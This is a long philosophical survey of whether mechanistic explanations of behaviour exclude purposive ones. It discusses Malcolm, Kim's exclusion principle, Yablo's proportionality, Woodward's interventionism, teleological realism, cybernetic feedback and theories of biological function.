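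Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, defends Malcolm's side with a different example. We see a man raise his arm and assume that he is waving to a friend, but we drop that explanation when a neurophysiologist tells us that a freak epileptic discharge made the muscles contract. Williamson asks why a physical explanation that ran to twenty volumes and reached into the "higher" regions of the brain should be any different. Goldman's reply suggests an answer. The discharge would have raised the arm whether or not the man had seen his friend, while the process in the twenty volumes would have gone differently if he hadn't. A physical cause excludes the purpose when it bypasses it, and a complete physical account might or might not describe such a cause.

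Malcolm's own final example shows the same thing. A boy misses a ball and runs after it, and Malcolm asks us to imagine that a technician could explain each movement from the states of the boy's nervous system, without regard to where the ball is. But if the boy is really chasing the ball, light from the ball changes those states, and he would have turned left if it had rolled left, whereas if the technician is steering him, he goes wherever the technician sends him.

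Goldman's case uses one neural state for each intention, which is probably too simple. Most philosophers think that different physical states can realise the same kind of mental state, and they call this *multiple realisation*. *Multiple-Realizability* gives the example of pain, which the firing of "c-fibres" might realise in us and the firing of "q-fibres" in an alien species. Each would be sufficient but not necessary for pain. Suppose that the man on the ladder could have been in any of five states.

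| State of his brain | Does he intend to fetch the hat? | Does he climb? |
|---|---|---|
| N₁ (his actual state) | Yes | Yes |
| N₂ (as N₁, but one cell fires a thousandth of a second later) | Yes | Yes |
| N₃ (a different pattern with the same upshot) | Yes | Yes |
| N₄ (he would rather buy a new hat) | No | No |
| N₅ (he hasn't noticed that the hat is gone) | No | No |

If he had not been in N₁, he would very likely have been in N₂ and would still have climbed. If he had not had the intention, he would have been in a state such as N₄ or N₅ instead of N₁, N₂ or N₃, and would have stayed on the ground. So N₁ was sufficient for the climb but not necessary, and the intention was necessary, although he could not have had it without a neural state such as N₁.

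This result depends on the rest of his brain and his circumstances. If he also meant to inspect the gutter, he might have climbed anyway, but he would then have had a second purpose, which doesn't help Malcolm. There may also be a state, which a skilled technician might be able to produce, that would send him up the ladder with no intention at all. But there was no technician, so this possibility doesn't show that he would have climbed without the intention. The table does take its middle column for granted, since a neural theory that used no mental words would list the five states without showing which of them were states of wanting a hat.

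### Kim's exclusion principle

Goldman's reply leaves the climb with two explanations, each apparently sufficient by itself. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought this needed further explanation, and his *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989, reprinted 1993) returns to the dispute to ask when one event can have two explanations. The abstract of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (Kim 1990), gives his answer as a general principle of explanatory exclusion, under which an event may have several explanations but at most one can be both complete and independent of the others.

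Kim, quoted in the blog post *quote of day* (2011), calls Goldman's case "inherently unstable". If the want and the neural state are each sufficient for the climb, this looks like overdetermination, as when lightning strikes a barn just as somebody drops a match in it. It would be very odd if everything we do had two separate causes. Goldman can answer that a law of nature connects the want with the neural state, so it is no coincidence that they occur together. But Kim points out that the more Goldman relies on this connection, the less plausible it is that there are two independent explanations. It is also unclear why the want and the neural state should not be parts of one sufficient cause. If the want moves the man's legs, it does so through his nerves, since nobody thinks that a desire acts directly on the muscles, like telekinesis.

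Kim thinks that only two relations between the want and the neural state would remove the instability. One is identity. If the man in the raincoat left the footprints and the butler left the footprints, there is only one culprit if the butler is the man in the raincoat. The other is dependence in one direction. A driver may be late because of a traffic jam and also because of the positions of the cars ahead of her, but these aren't independent causes, because the jam depends on the cars. Kim therefore accepts that the man's climb can have both a neural and a purposive explanation, but denies that both can be complete and independent.

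Even if the man's intention is identical with a physical state, his purpose may not explain his movement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes this objection to Donald Davidson, who held that each mental event is a physical event under another description. A heavy green pear tips a scale because it is heavy, not because it is green. Similarly, the man's intention might be identical with his being in N₁, yet move his legs only because of its electrical properties. The objection is serious, but the pear example also suggests a reply. We dismiss the pear's colour because a yellow pear of the same weight would also have tipped the scale. By the same test, the intention does matter, because without it the man would have stayed on the ground.

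Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, reports that Kim at first counted dependent mental causes as causes but had stopped by 2005. Kim came to think that if a neural state is enough to produce the effect, calling the mental state a "derivative" cause of it is a gimmick that changes nothing. Moore argues that the same should apply to explanations. On his stronger principle, a causal relation between events has only one complete explanation, and we can drop all the others, including the dependent ones. For example, once we can explain why someone sleeps by changes in the connections between her brain cells, we no longer need to mention that she was tired.

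Moore relies on the rule that we should not multiply explanations without necessity, but whether an explanation is necessary depends on what it is for. The changes in the brain cells may be enough to produce sleep, but a parent who wants to know why a child fell asleep at dinner, and how to prevent it tomorrow, still needs to hear that the child was tired. Kim's later view would also exclude the traffic jam, unless the jam is identical to the cars in their positions. If he says that it is, he can also say that this man's intention is identical to N₁. The philosopher Lee McIntyre reads even Kim's earlier papers as allowing only one genuine explanation, a reductive one, wherever such dependence holds.

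### Which claim to give up

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the modern problem as four claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together.

1. Some events have mental causes.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Mental causes of behaviour are distinct from physical causes.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.

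For Malcolm, the choice is between the first claim and the second. Williamson gives up the second and believes that free action requires some physical events to have no sufficient physical cause. Someone who accepts Kim's identity view gives up the third. The remaining option is to reject the fourth, or the idea behind it that nothing else can contribute to an event that has a sufficient physical cause. Hilary Putnam, Stephen Yablo and James Woodward each support this option in a different way.

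Putnam's example, from "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), is a board with two holes, a 1-inch square and a circle 1 inch in diameter. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides fits through the square hole but not the round one. The shapes and the rigidity of the materials explain this, since the diagonal of the peg's face is √2 × 15/16, or about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for the circle. In principle, a physicist could also treat the peg and the board as clouds of particles and calculate every path they might take. Putnam thinks this would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because it hides the relevant facts among irrelevant details. The geometric explanation would work just as well for a steel peg and a steel board.

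The peg example makes it plausible that a purposive explanation can be better than a complete neural one, since "he wanted his hat" covers N₁, N₂ and N₃ alike. It is less clear that the neural explanation would fail to explain the action at all. Sober (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, lists among the reductionist's claims that a lower-level science can in principle explain every single occurrence that a higher-level science can. This could be true even if the lower-level explanation were long and dull, and anyone who wanted to know why the peg scratched the board in one particular spot would need some of the details. Nor does the example show that the intention is a cause. *Non Reductionism and Explanatory Exclusion* (2001) describes philosophers who hold that mental properties can be relevant to behaviour without helping to cause it. According to the paper,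 Kim objects that a causal explanation has to give the event's causal history. Putnam's followers can use the peg alone to defend the intention as an explanation against him only if they give up the assumption that a good explanation of an action always names something that helped to produce it.

In "Mental Causation" (1992), Yablo argues that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means roughly that it includes enough to bring about the effect and nothing the effect didn't need. His example is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but it would be strange to conclude that its being red was irrelevant. Being scarlet is too specific to be the proportional cause, because Sophie would also have pecked at crimson, and being coloured is too general, because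 she would have ignored blue. The proportional cause is the triangle's being red. If an intention is related to its neural realisers as red is to its shades, then the two don't compete as causes, and the intention is the proportional cause of the climb.

The cases differ in that anyone who understands the word "scarlet" knows that scarlet things are red, whereas nobody could tell from a description of N₁ that it was an intention to fetch a hat. Yablo answers that the more specific state only has to make the less specific one necessary, and that we needn't be able to see this from the concepts. The two explanations also account for different effects. Malcolm's second step concerned the man's moving in exactly the way he did. N₂ would have made him put his foot on the rung a thousandth of a second later, so N₁, and not the intention, is proportional to the exact movement. The intention is proportional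 to his climbing the ladder at all. Similarly, Socrates's bones explain the angle of his knees but not his staying in prison.

The encyclopedia describes an account by Christian List and Peter Menzies that takes proportionality further than Yablo does. On their account, an effect would occur with its cause and would not occur without it. N₁ fails this test as a cause of the climb, since the climb would also have happened with N₂ instead. So the intention is a cause and N₁ isn't, which is the reverse of what the exclusion argument concludes. Menzies welcomes this result, but critics object that it threatens the second of the four claims, that every caused physical event has a sufficient physical *cause*. They have a point, because someone who says that the scarlet patch made Sophie peck has given more detail than necessary but hasn't said anything false. It seems better to count both the intention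 and N₁ as causes. Yablo's opponents would then have to give up the assumption that a sufficient cause makes everything else irrelevant. They could still reply that proportionality only determines which cause to mention, in which case Yablo, like Putnam, has defended the higher-level explanation without showing that it identifies a cause.

Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) is harder to set aside in this way, because he defines causes by what would happen in a suitable experiment. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first while holding other relevant factors constant. Beliefs and intentions easily pass this test. If we persuade someone that carrots are poisonous, for example, he stops eating them.

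Michael Baumgartner objects that the experiment is impossible. To test the intention properly, we would have to change it while holding the neural state fixed, and nobody can do that if mental facts supervene on physical ones. Woodward replies that we need not hold fixed what can't vary independently. This seems reasonable, since we accept that heating a room makes people take off their coats, although we can't raise the temperature while keeping the motion of the air molecules the same. The requirement is useful where two things can vary independently. Kim compares mental events with the shadow of a knife, which accompanies the cut but doesn't make it. We can remove the shadow by shining a second lamp on it, and the knife still cuts. No experiment could remove an intention and leave its neural state in place, so none could show that the intention had no effect, or that it did something its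 neural state did not.

Kim would say that this misses the question, because he thinks a cause must *produce* its effect, and only the neurons do that. If he is right, the intention is a cause only if it is identical with something in the brain. Woodward has to give up the idea that causing always means producing, but some philosophers don't think this is much of a loss, because physicists don't seem to use that idea either. Suppose a neighbour shouts that the hat has blown down again, and the man comes off the ladder because his intention has changed. She doesn't need to know whether he is in N₁ or N₂ to do this. On Woodward's account, her success would be evidence that the intention was a cause of his climbing as well as an explanation of it.

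## The case for teleological explanation

Most of the replies to Malcolm defend the man's intention as a cause of his climb. But if asked what he is doing on the ladder, the man will probably say he is climbing it to get his hat. He mentions only something that hasn't happened yet, not an earlier event, and it may never happen, since the wind could carry the hat off before he reaches it. His answer is a teleological explanation, which says that something happens because of what it tends to bring about. We explain objects this way too. Tugby, in *Teleology*, gives the example of a knife that is sharp because its function is to cut.

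Teleological explanation need not imply that the future causes the past, as the American philosopher C. J. Ducasse explains in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, written in the 1920s. Suppose a plant will live only if its soil is moist. Its survival next month can't explain why the soil is moist today, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. But a gardener may water the plant because she believes it needs water and wants it to live, and she has that belief and desire before she waters it. The plant's future survival enters the explanation only as something she has in mind. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a similar point about looking for lost car keys, where past experience, rather than a future event, guides the search.

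Ducasse calls an act purposive if the agent believes it will have a certain result, desires that result, and acts because of the belief and the desire together. He thinks it makes no difference whether we describe the belief and desire in terms of consciousness or of neurons, so he sees no conflict between mechanism and teleology. His definition makes purposive explanation a kind of causal explanation, and several later philosophers have thought that this misses what is distinctive about purposive explanation.

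### Behaviour that the goal requires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), attacks behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain what animals and people do without mentioning their purposes. On his account, a teleological explanation says that behaviour occurs because it is what the goal requires. If B is some behaviour and G is a goal, the law behind the explanation has roughly this form:

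If the system and its surroundings are in a state in which B is required for G, then B occurs.

The condition is a fact about the present. While the hat is on the roof and the ladder is against the wall, getting the hat already requires climbing, whether or not anyone ever gets it. Taylor contrasts laws of this kind with Newton's principle of inertia, under which no direction of movement is special. Under a teleological law, one particular result will come about unless something prevents it.

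Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, restates the idea in a way that is easier to test. An animal is "A/G" if its build and situation mean that it will soon become G if it does A. G is the animal's goal if, for any A, the animal does A whenever it is A/G and is physically able to. So a predator whose goal is eating will kill when killing leads to eating, and climb when climbing does. Killing and climbing have little in common as movements, and we could not have predicted both from a record of the animal's past muscle movements.

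Taylor thought that evidence should settle whether teleological laws hold. Suppose a rat has learned to run through a maze to some food, and an experimenter floods the maze. If the rat had learned only a chain of leg movements, each set off by a particular stimulus, we would expect it to get lost. If it swims to the food by the same route, and takes a short cut when someone removes a wall, the law about the goal has predicted its behaviour better than the list of movements. The evidence would favour the list of movements if the rat could see the food in a new place but kept running to the old one.

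Ringen's *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* uses Taylor's analysis to examine the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". Operant behaviour is behaviour whose frequency depends on its consequences, such as pressing a lever for food, and Skinner contrasted it with reflexes. Ringen concludes that the analysis gives Skinner's claim a little support.

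Different evidence bears on Taylor's stronger claim that the laws about goals are basic. A thermostat satisfies Bennett's condition, since it turns on the heating whenever that will bring the room to the set temperature, but an engineer can explain this behavior from the wiring. If neuroscientists could do the same for people, the laws about our goals would hold only because the neural laws do, just as fasting makes people hungry only because it starves their cells. A complete mechanical description, with its laws, would let neuroscientists do this, at least in principle. So anyone who thinks that such a description covers everything people do should reject Taylor's stronger claim.

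Taylor himself treats the prospect of such a neuroscience as a puzzle. In *How is mechanism conceivable?* (1985), he asks whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanist. He says that, to common sense, it seems natural to assume that there is no limit to what neurophysiology can explain and that its explanations will be mechanistic, but that we are also alarmed by what a complete explanation of that kind would show about us. One way out would be a science of the brain whose laws refer to goals. That is possible, but the failure of a particular behaviourist theory to predict what a rat does is weak evidence for it, because a better mechanical theory might succeed.

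The weaker claim, that laws about goals are true and explain behaviour without being basic, avoids this difficulty but needs some revision. The man may not need the ladder to get his hat, because he could use the drainpipe. He may also climb the ladder when the hat has already blown into the next garden, where climbing won't help him get it. The natural revision is to say that he does what he *takes* to lead to his goal, and Bennett does treat belief and desire as part of a wider theory of goals. But what someone takes to be the case is a matter of content, so the revised law uses a notion that a mechanical description leaves out.

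### Purposes that are not causes

George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon hold that purposes explain actions, but not by causing them. Wilson defended this view in *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1989). Schueler argues in *Reasons and Purposes* (2003) that a person's beliefs and desires make sense of what she did only if we also take her to have had a purpose in doing it. Sehon calls his version *teleological realism*.

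In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland says that Sehon's basic form of explanation is "A φd in order to ψ", as in "Joan went to the kitchen in order to get a glass of wine". We judge whether such an explanation is right by two principles. Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, and they have goals that are of value, in both cases given their circumstances, what they know and their other attitudes. This form of explanation doesn't apply to a heat-seeking missile, since we can explain its turns causally and it has no values. Sehon also excludes wasps, but he includes cats, because a cat's behaviour is rich enough for us to say that being fed or let outside is of value from its point of view.

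Sehon agrees that every purposive action has some causal story, but he denies that these stories share anything that physical science could describe. He concludes that nobody can derive the two principles from physical science, and that people's conformity to them is therefore a brute fact. He admits that a theory that explained this fact would be better than his, other things being equal.

Stoutland instead objects that many reasons are not goals. If a friend waves from across the street and I wave back, I am responding to something that has already happened, not trying to bring something about. He thinks Sehon confuses describing an action with explaining it. "He meant to wave" identifies the action, while "his friend had waved" explains why he did it. This is a fair objection to the claim that all explanations by reasons mention goals, but it doesn't affect cases like the ladder, where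 the man plainly has a goal.

### Davidson's challenge

In 1963 Donald Davidson raised a problem for the view that reasons are not causes. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to go to Chicago because she would like to see both Carol and Steve, who live there. She goes, but only to see Carol. Both reasons make sense of the trip equally well, so something else must distinguish the one she acted on. Davidson's answer is that her wish to see Carol caused her to go and her wish to see Steve did not.

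The same problem can arise for our teacher. She might have wanted both to give her class an example and to try out a new pen, but have written the three sentences only to give the example. If purposes aren't causes, it is hard to see what makes this true.

Sehon answers by asking what the person would have done if her goals had required different things. If Amelie would have gone to Boston had Carol moved there, and would have stayed at home had only Steve been in Chicago, then she was going to Chicago in order to see Carol. Similarly, the teacher would have picked up her old pen if the new one had run dry, but she wouldn't have written anything if the class had been cancelled.

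These questions are a good way of finding out someone's purpose, but they can mislead. Capraru describes a shopper who goes to the supermarket because avocados are cheap on Thursdays. He is also running out of yogurt, but he never thinks of it. If he had learned that the avocado offer was cancelled, he would have looked at his shopping list, seen "yogurt" and gone anyway. So he would have gone without the reason he acted on, and a simple test of that kind would wrongly tell us that the avocados weren't his reason. (Capraru aims this example at a related theory, not at Sehon's.)

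A review of Sehon's later book *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same kind of doubt, using the example of a man called Joe who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Joe would still have turned it up if his wife had been out, which suggests that he meant to scare the cat but doesn't prove it. The reviewer suspects that what Joe would have done depends on what his reasons were, and so can't be used to determine them.

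Sehon thinks that counterfactuals like these settle which purpose a person had. But he also thinks that facts about purposes make the counterfactuals true, and that those facts don't need anything non-teleological to make them true. So if we ask what makes it true that Amelie went for Carol's sake, his final answer is that she went in order to see Carol. This is consistent, and every theory has to take some facts as basic. But he answers Davidson's question by refusing to look for a further fact, when the question seemed to call for one.

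Davidson's answer is also incomplete, as he knew. In his later example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realises that he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused his grip to loosen, yet he didn't loosen it for that reason, or on purpose. The flustered pupil raises the same difficulty, since his premises caused his conclusion although he didn't infer it. A causal theory has to say which causal routes count, and Sehon argues that nobody has done so.

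Capraru agrees that opponents of causal theories have plausible replies to Davidson, but raises a new challenge. People very often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons, though not perfectly. We would expect this if reasons help to cause actions, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson said it was a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective in view won't even try to act. Capraru objects that people's rationality often has an explanation, and imagines sleeping badly and eating a whole pie meant for guests, then sleeping well and behaving sensibly the next day. The sensible behaviour depends on having slept, so it is not a fundamental fact.

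This seems to be a good argument against the claim that purposes have no causal role at all. It is weaker against someone who claims only that "in order to" doesn't *mean* anything causal, which Capraru allows may be true. It also counts against Sehon's argument from the lack of a common causal story. Biologists don't expect a single physical description to fit every case of natural selection, but they don't conclude that adaptation is a brute fact. Cognitive scientists might likewise find a common causal story about reasons and actions that physicists couldn't.

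### The Martians

The American philosopher Alfred Mele uses Malcolm's ladder example to argue that a person's movements can fit his goals perfectly without being his actions. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat. Martians read his mind, paralyse him and move his muscles with electrical jolts, so that his body climbs just as he intended. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they stop controlling him. Norm's behaviour suits his goals and would have differed if his goals had. Sehon's principles therefore imply that he climbs the ladder in order to get his hat, yet the Martians seem to be doing the climbing.

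According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting. If Norm had been about to shoot someone, and the Martians had moved his trigger finger as he intended, we would hold him responsible. Sehon compares him with Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Her doctors put a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then moves it as she planned, using a second device in the finger. Most of us would say that Jane moves her finger.

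The reviewer objects that we would hold Norm responsible for the shooting only if we already thought he had done it. He also imagines a woman who can't carry out her intentions herself, so a computer moves her body whenever she forms one. He thinks it reasonable to deny that she raises her hand, in which case we should say the same about Jane's finger. This seems less convincing than the objection about responsibility. A device that reliably does what she intends is a replacement for her nerves, and it is hard to see why it should matter what the device is made of.

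The Martians are different because they can choose. If they got bored, Norm would stay on the ground, however much he wanted his hat. Each movement depends on their decision as well as his, which may be why we hesitate to call the climb his. If so, whether Norm acts depends on how his movements came about, not only on whether they suit his goals. Sehon can't easily accept this, because he holds that the causal history of behaviour is irrelevant to whether it is a free action, and he counts all goal-directed actions as free.

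In a variation, the Martians start moving Norm before he has thought of climbing. Sehon agrees that Norm isn't acting then, because he would be amazed to find his body on a ladder, so the goal doesn't make sense of his behavior. The reviewer answers that amazement is a poor test of whether someone has a purpose, since we sometimes surprise ourselves. He was once deep in thought and found himself in the kitchen, where the smell of fresh cookies had led him.

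The case suggests that we mean more than "his movements served his aims" when we say that someone did something for a purpose. But it doesn't show that causes are enough. Norm's intention helps cause his climb, by way of the Martians, so a causal theorist who thinks that Norm isn't acting must also explain what is wrong with this route.

### Building a purpose from feedback

The accounts so far explain purposes by beliefs and desires or treat them as irreducible. Another approach tries to build purposes out of parts that have none. Its best-known early statement grew out of wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how they tried to make a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They set out the approach in a short paper with the physiologist Arturo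 Rosenblueth, which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving toward any final position. They define teleological behaviour more narrowly, as behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next.

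A thermostat is a simpler example than a torpedo. Suppose someone has set it to 20°C.

1. The room cools to 19°C.
2. A strip made of two metals bends as it cools, because one of them shrinks more than the other.
3. The bent strip closes a switch, which starts the boiler.
4. The room warms up, and the strip straightens.
5. Slightly above 20°C the switch opens and the boiler stops.
6. The room loses heat through the walls, and the process begins again.

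We can describe each of these steps without the word "goal", as an earlier event causing a later one. Yet the thermostat will bring the room back towards 20°C after someone opens a window, the night turns cold or a crowd of visitors leaves.

How well feedback works depends on how strongly the system reacts to an error. Take a system that can both heat and cool, and ignore the heat lost through the walls. Let e be the difference between 20°C and the present temperature, and suppose that in each step the system changes the temperature by k times e. Then

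next e = (1 − k) × present e.

If the room starts at 16°C and k is 0.5, the temperatures are 16, 18, 19 and 19.5, which approach the goal. If k is 1.5, they are 16, 22, 19 and 20.5, so the system overshoots but still settles. If k is 2.5, they are 16, 26, 11 and 33.5, and each correction leaves the room further from the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

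The paper also explains that teleology is compatible with determinism because negative feedback doesn't require causes that come after their effects. It argues that scientists rejected teleology because people had defined it to include such causes, and that in doing so they also discarded the useful notion of purpose.

One objection to the feedback account is that a goal may not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposeful behaviour needs "signals from the goal", but the man on the ladder may be climbing to get a hat that is no longer on the roof and so sends no signals from there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this objection in 1959. The thermostat suggests a reply, since it doesn't receive signals from a future room at 20°C either. It compares the present temperature with an internal setting, which exists even if the boiler is broken and the room never warms up. So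 a defender of the feedback account should say that the goal is whatever the internal setting stands for.

But it isn't obvious what the setting stands for. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the strip stays warm and the room goes cold. The thermostat's goal might have been to keep the room at 20°C, which it has failed to do, or to keep the strip at 20°C, which it is doing as well as it can. Engineers will say the first, because that is what they built it for, but nothing in the steps above settles which is right.

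Another objection is that feedback is too common to be a sign of purpose. *The Things We Do* uses a flush toilet as its first example of a feedback device. A float opens a valve when the water level falls and closes it when the tank has refilled. Ducasse had already discussed such a tank and thought it purely mechanical. In his view, we call the original water level an "end" and not just an "effect" only because we are interested in it. He thought that a prospector digging for gold does have a purpose, because the prospector believes there may be gold in the ground and wants to find some. Ducasse denied purpose even to a squirrel that stores nuts, assuming that it doesn't think about next winter.

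Feedback distinguishes the tank from a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, because the marble has no part that registers its distance from the bottom and controls a separate source of energy. Researchers have also proposed numerical measures of how goal-directed a system is. But someone who agrees with Ducasse can still deny that tanks want anything while granting that they regulate things.

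Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, attributes the problem to treating organisms as artefacts. An artefact gets its purpose from the people who make or use it, whereas an organism's own activity is directed at its growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas argues that a goal must originate in an agent whose goal it is, and that the cybernetic account can't accommodate one. If someone turns the dial to 25°C, the thermostat will regulate the room just as well as before, and it has nothing to gain or lose by the change. This is a good reason to think that 20°C was the householder's goal. But it doesn't show that feedback plays no part in the householder's own purposes, since a body that couldn't correct its errors couldn't carry out most of those purposes.

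### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* notes that functions are in some sense normative. A heart ought to pump, so one that doesn't is failing, but nothing would be wrong with a silent heart that pumped well.

An earlier approach tried to avoid teleology altogether. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Ernest Nagel took "the function of the heart is to pump blood" to mean that organisms with circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. But those organisms presumably also produce heartbeat sounds only if they have a heart, so the translation needs something more to avoid counting those sounds as a function of the heart.

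Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Applied to the heart, the first condition is about the past. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and left offspring with similar hearts, so hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped. Nobody thinks that hearts exist because they thump. Pumping is therefore a *selected effect*, an effect that explains, through selection, why things of that kind exist. The explanation cites what earlier hearts did, so it doesn't require an effect to precede its cause. Twenty years later, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged in *Functions* that Wright's article had decisively changed the debate, and that much of the later literature had in effect refined its idea.

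Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's two conditions. A scientist builds a laser supplied with chlorine through a rubber hose. The hose leaks, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak, so Wright's conditions imply that the leak's function is to release gas, which is absurd. Defenders usually reply by also requiring real selection, in which things of a kind reproduce, or people copy them, because of what earlier ones did. The leak did not arise this way, so releasing gas does not count as its function.

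Critics also point out that William Harvey discovered what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have meant anything about natural selection. This objection is less serious, because people talked about water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and Wright's successors can likewise say that they have discovered what functions are, not what Harvey had in mind. Capraru (2024), in *Teleological functional explanations*, still finds that theories of this type can assign too many functions or too few. To fix this, he adds the condition that the effect must contribute to a goal, and he argues that the same analysis then covers functions that come from evolution and those that come from people's intentions.

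Robert Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), rejects an assumption behind this approach, that we cite a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. He thinks philosophers had never properly defended it. In his view, biologists cite functions to explain how a larger system manages to do something. Roughly, a part's function is to do Z, relative to some capacity of the whole system, if the part can do Z and its doing Z helps explain that capacity. The heart's function in circulation is to pump because its pumping partly explains circulation, and we can identify that function without knowing where hearts came from.

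Cummins's account fits much of what physiologists do, and it would have suited Harvey. But it makes functions depend on which capacity we want to explain. If we are explaining how a body lets a doctor with a stethoscope detect a faulty valve, the thumping is a function of the heart. Cummins can reply that such an analysis is less interesting, but not that it is wrong. His definition also implies that a heart too damaged to pump no longer has the function of pumping, because it lacks the capacity, whereas we want to say that it has the function but can't perform it. The selected-effect account easily allows this, since the damaged heart descends from hearts that pumped. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes these as the two accounts that have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s. They may not be rivals, because a biologist can ask both how the heart contributes to circulation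 and why animals have hearts.

### The thermostat, the heart and the teacher

The accounts agree about very little once we apply them to the same cases.

| Account | Thermostat | Heart | Teacher writing about Moby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological realism | It has no goals of its own, since causes explain all it does. | It is not an agent, so it does nothing in order to achieve anything. | She writes in order to give her class an example. |
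| Feedback | Its goal is the temperature on the dial. | The system that regulates blood pressure has a goal, and the heart is part of it. | She has a goal if she notices mistakes and corrects them. |
| Selected effect | It is for controlling temperature, because people keep making thermostats that do so. | It is for pumping, not for thumping. | Evolution may explain why people can reason and teach, but not why she chose this example. |
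| Causal role | Its function in the heating system is to switch the boiler. | Its function in circulation is to pump. | Her writing has a function in the lesson, and another in using up the ink. |

The mechanical accounts explain the thermostat and the heart well, but the teacher less well. Feedback explains how she keeps her writing on the line, and perhaps why she crosses out "fish" and writes "mammal". But her equivalent of the thermostat's setting has to be something like her idea of a good example, and that idea has content. Cummins's account gives her writing a function in the lesson whether or not she cares about the lesson.

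Wright's formula does not account for the teacher's purpose in writing the sentences on her sheet of paper. On that formula, they are there because they illustrate a valid argument. But if she had made the pupil's mistake and written down an invalid argument, believing it to be valid, they couldn't have been there for that reason. Her purpose would have been the same, and only her belief about the sentences would explain why she wrote them. Some philosophers use selection to explain content as well, and if they succeed, the mechanical accounts may be able to explain her purpose too. Until then, those accounts explain how a system can regulate itself and why it has the parts it has, but not what she was trying to do.

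### More than one kind of teleological explanation

Nahas (2025), in *The Case for Pluralism About Teleological Explanation*, argues against the assumption, made by most of these writers, that all teleological explanations work in the same way. The usual answer to the worry about backward causation treats the consequence as a past cause, as the selected-effect account does. Another answer is that teleological explanations aren't causal at all. Nahas holds that there are both causal and non-causal teleological explanations, and that they are compatible because they explain different aspects of the same purposive phenomena.

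Nahas's dissertation compares two recent theories of this kind. The *autonomy theory* explains why an organism's parts exist by their causal contribution to the whole that maintains them. A heart, for example, helps keep alive the body that nourishes it. The *ecological approach* uses an organism's goals to explain what it does, and treats this explanation as non-causal. Nahas judges that the autonomy theory explains more about how purposes are physically possible, but that the ecological approach covers more teleological explanations, at the risk of leaving it unclear which systems they apply to.

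*Mechanism and purpose (2012)* offers one way to understand how an explanation of behaviour could be non-causal, which is meant to be consistent with the completeness of mechanism. On this account, any scientific explanation needs a relation that stays constant as conditions vary, and a description that makes the relation intelligible. A mechanism and its effect can stand in such a relation, and it seems that a goal and whatever leads to it can too. For example, a causal explanation of why a gecko looks like a dead leaf is that predators missed its leaf-like ancestors. If the gecko also moves to a new branch whenever the old one leaves it exposed, "it goes where it is hidden" describes something constant that no single sequence of muscle movements would reveal.

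Pluralism of this kind avoids Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion if the two explanations concern different things, or if the one that cites the goal depends on the causal one. It seems right about the gecko but helps less with Amelie, because Davidson asked a single question about her, which was what makes it true that she went to Chicago to see Carol and not Steve. A pluralist could say that her wish to see Carol both caused the trip and explained it in some non-causal way. Capraru objects that if the causal and non-causal relations always link the same reasons to the same actions, this match needs an explanation, and the simplest one is that they are a single relation.

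## Whether the physical facts settle what a text or a computation means

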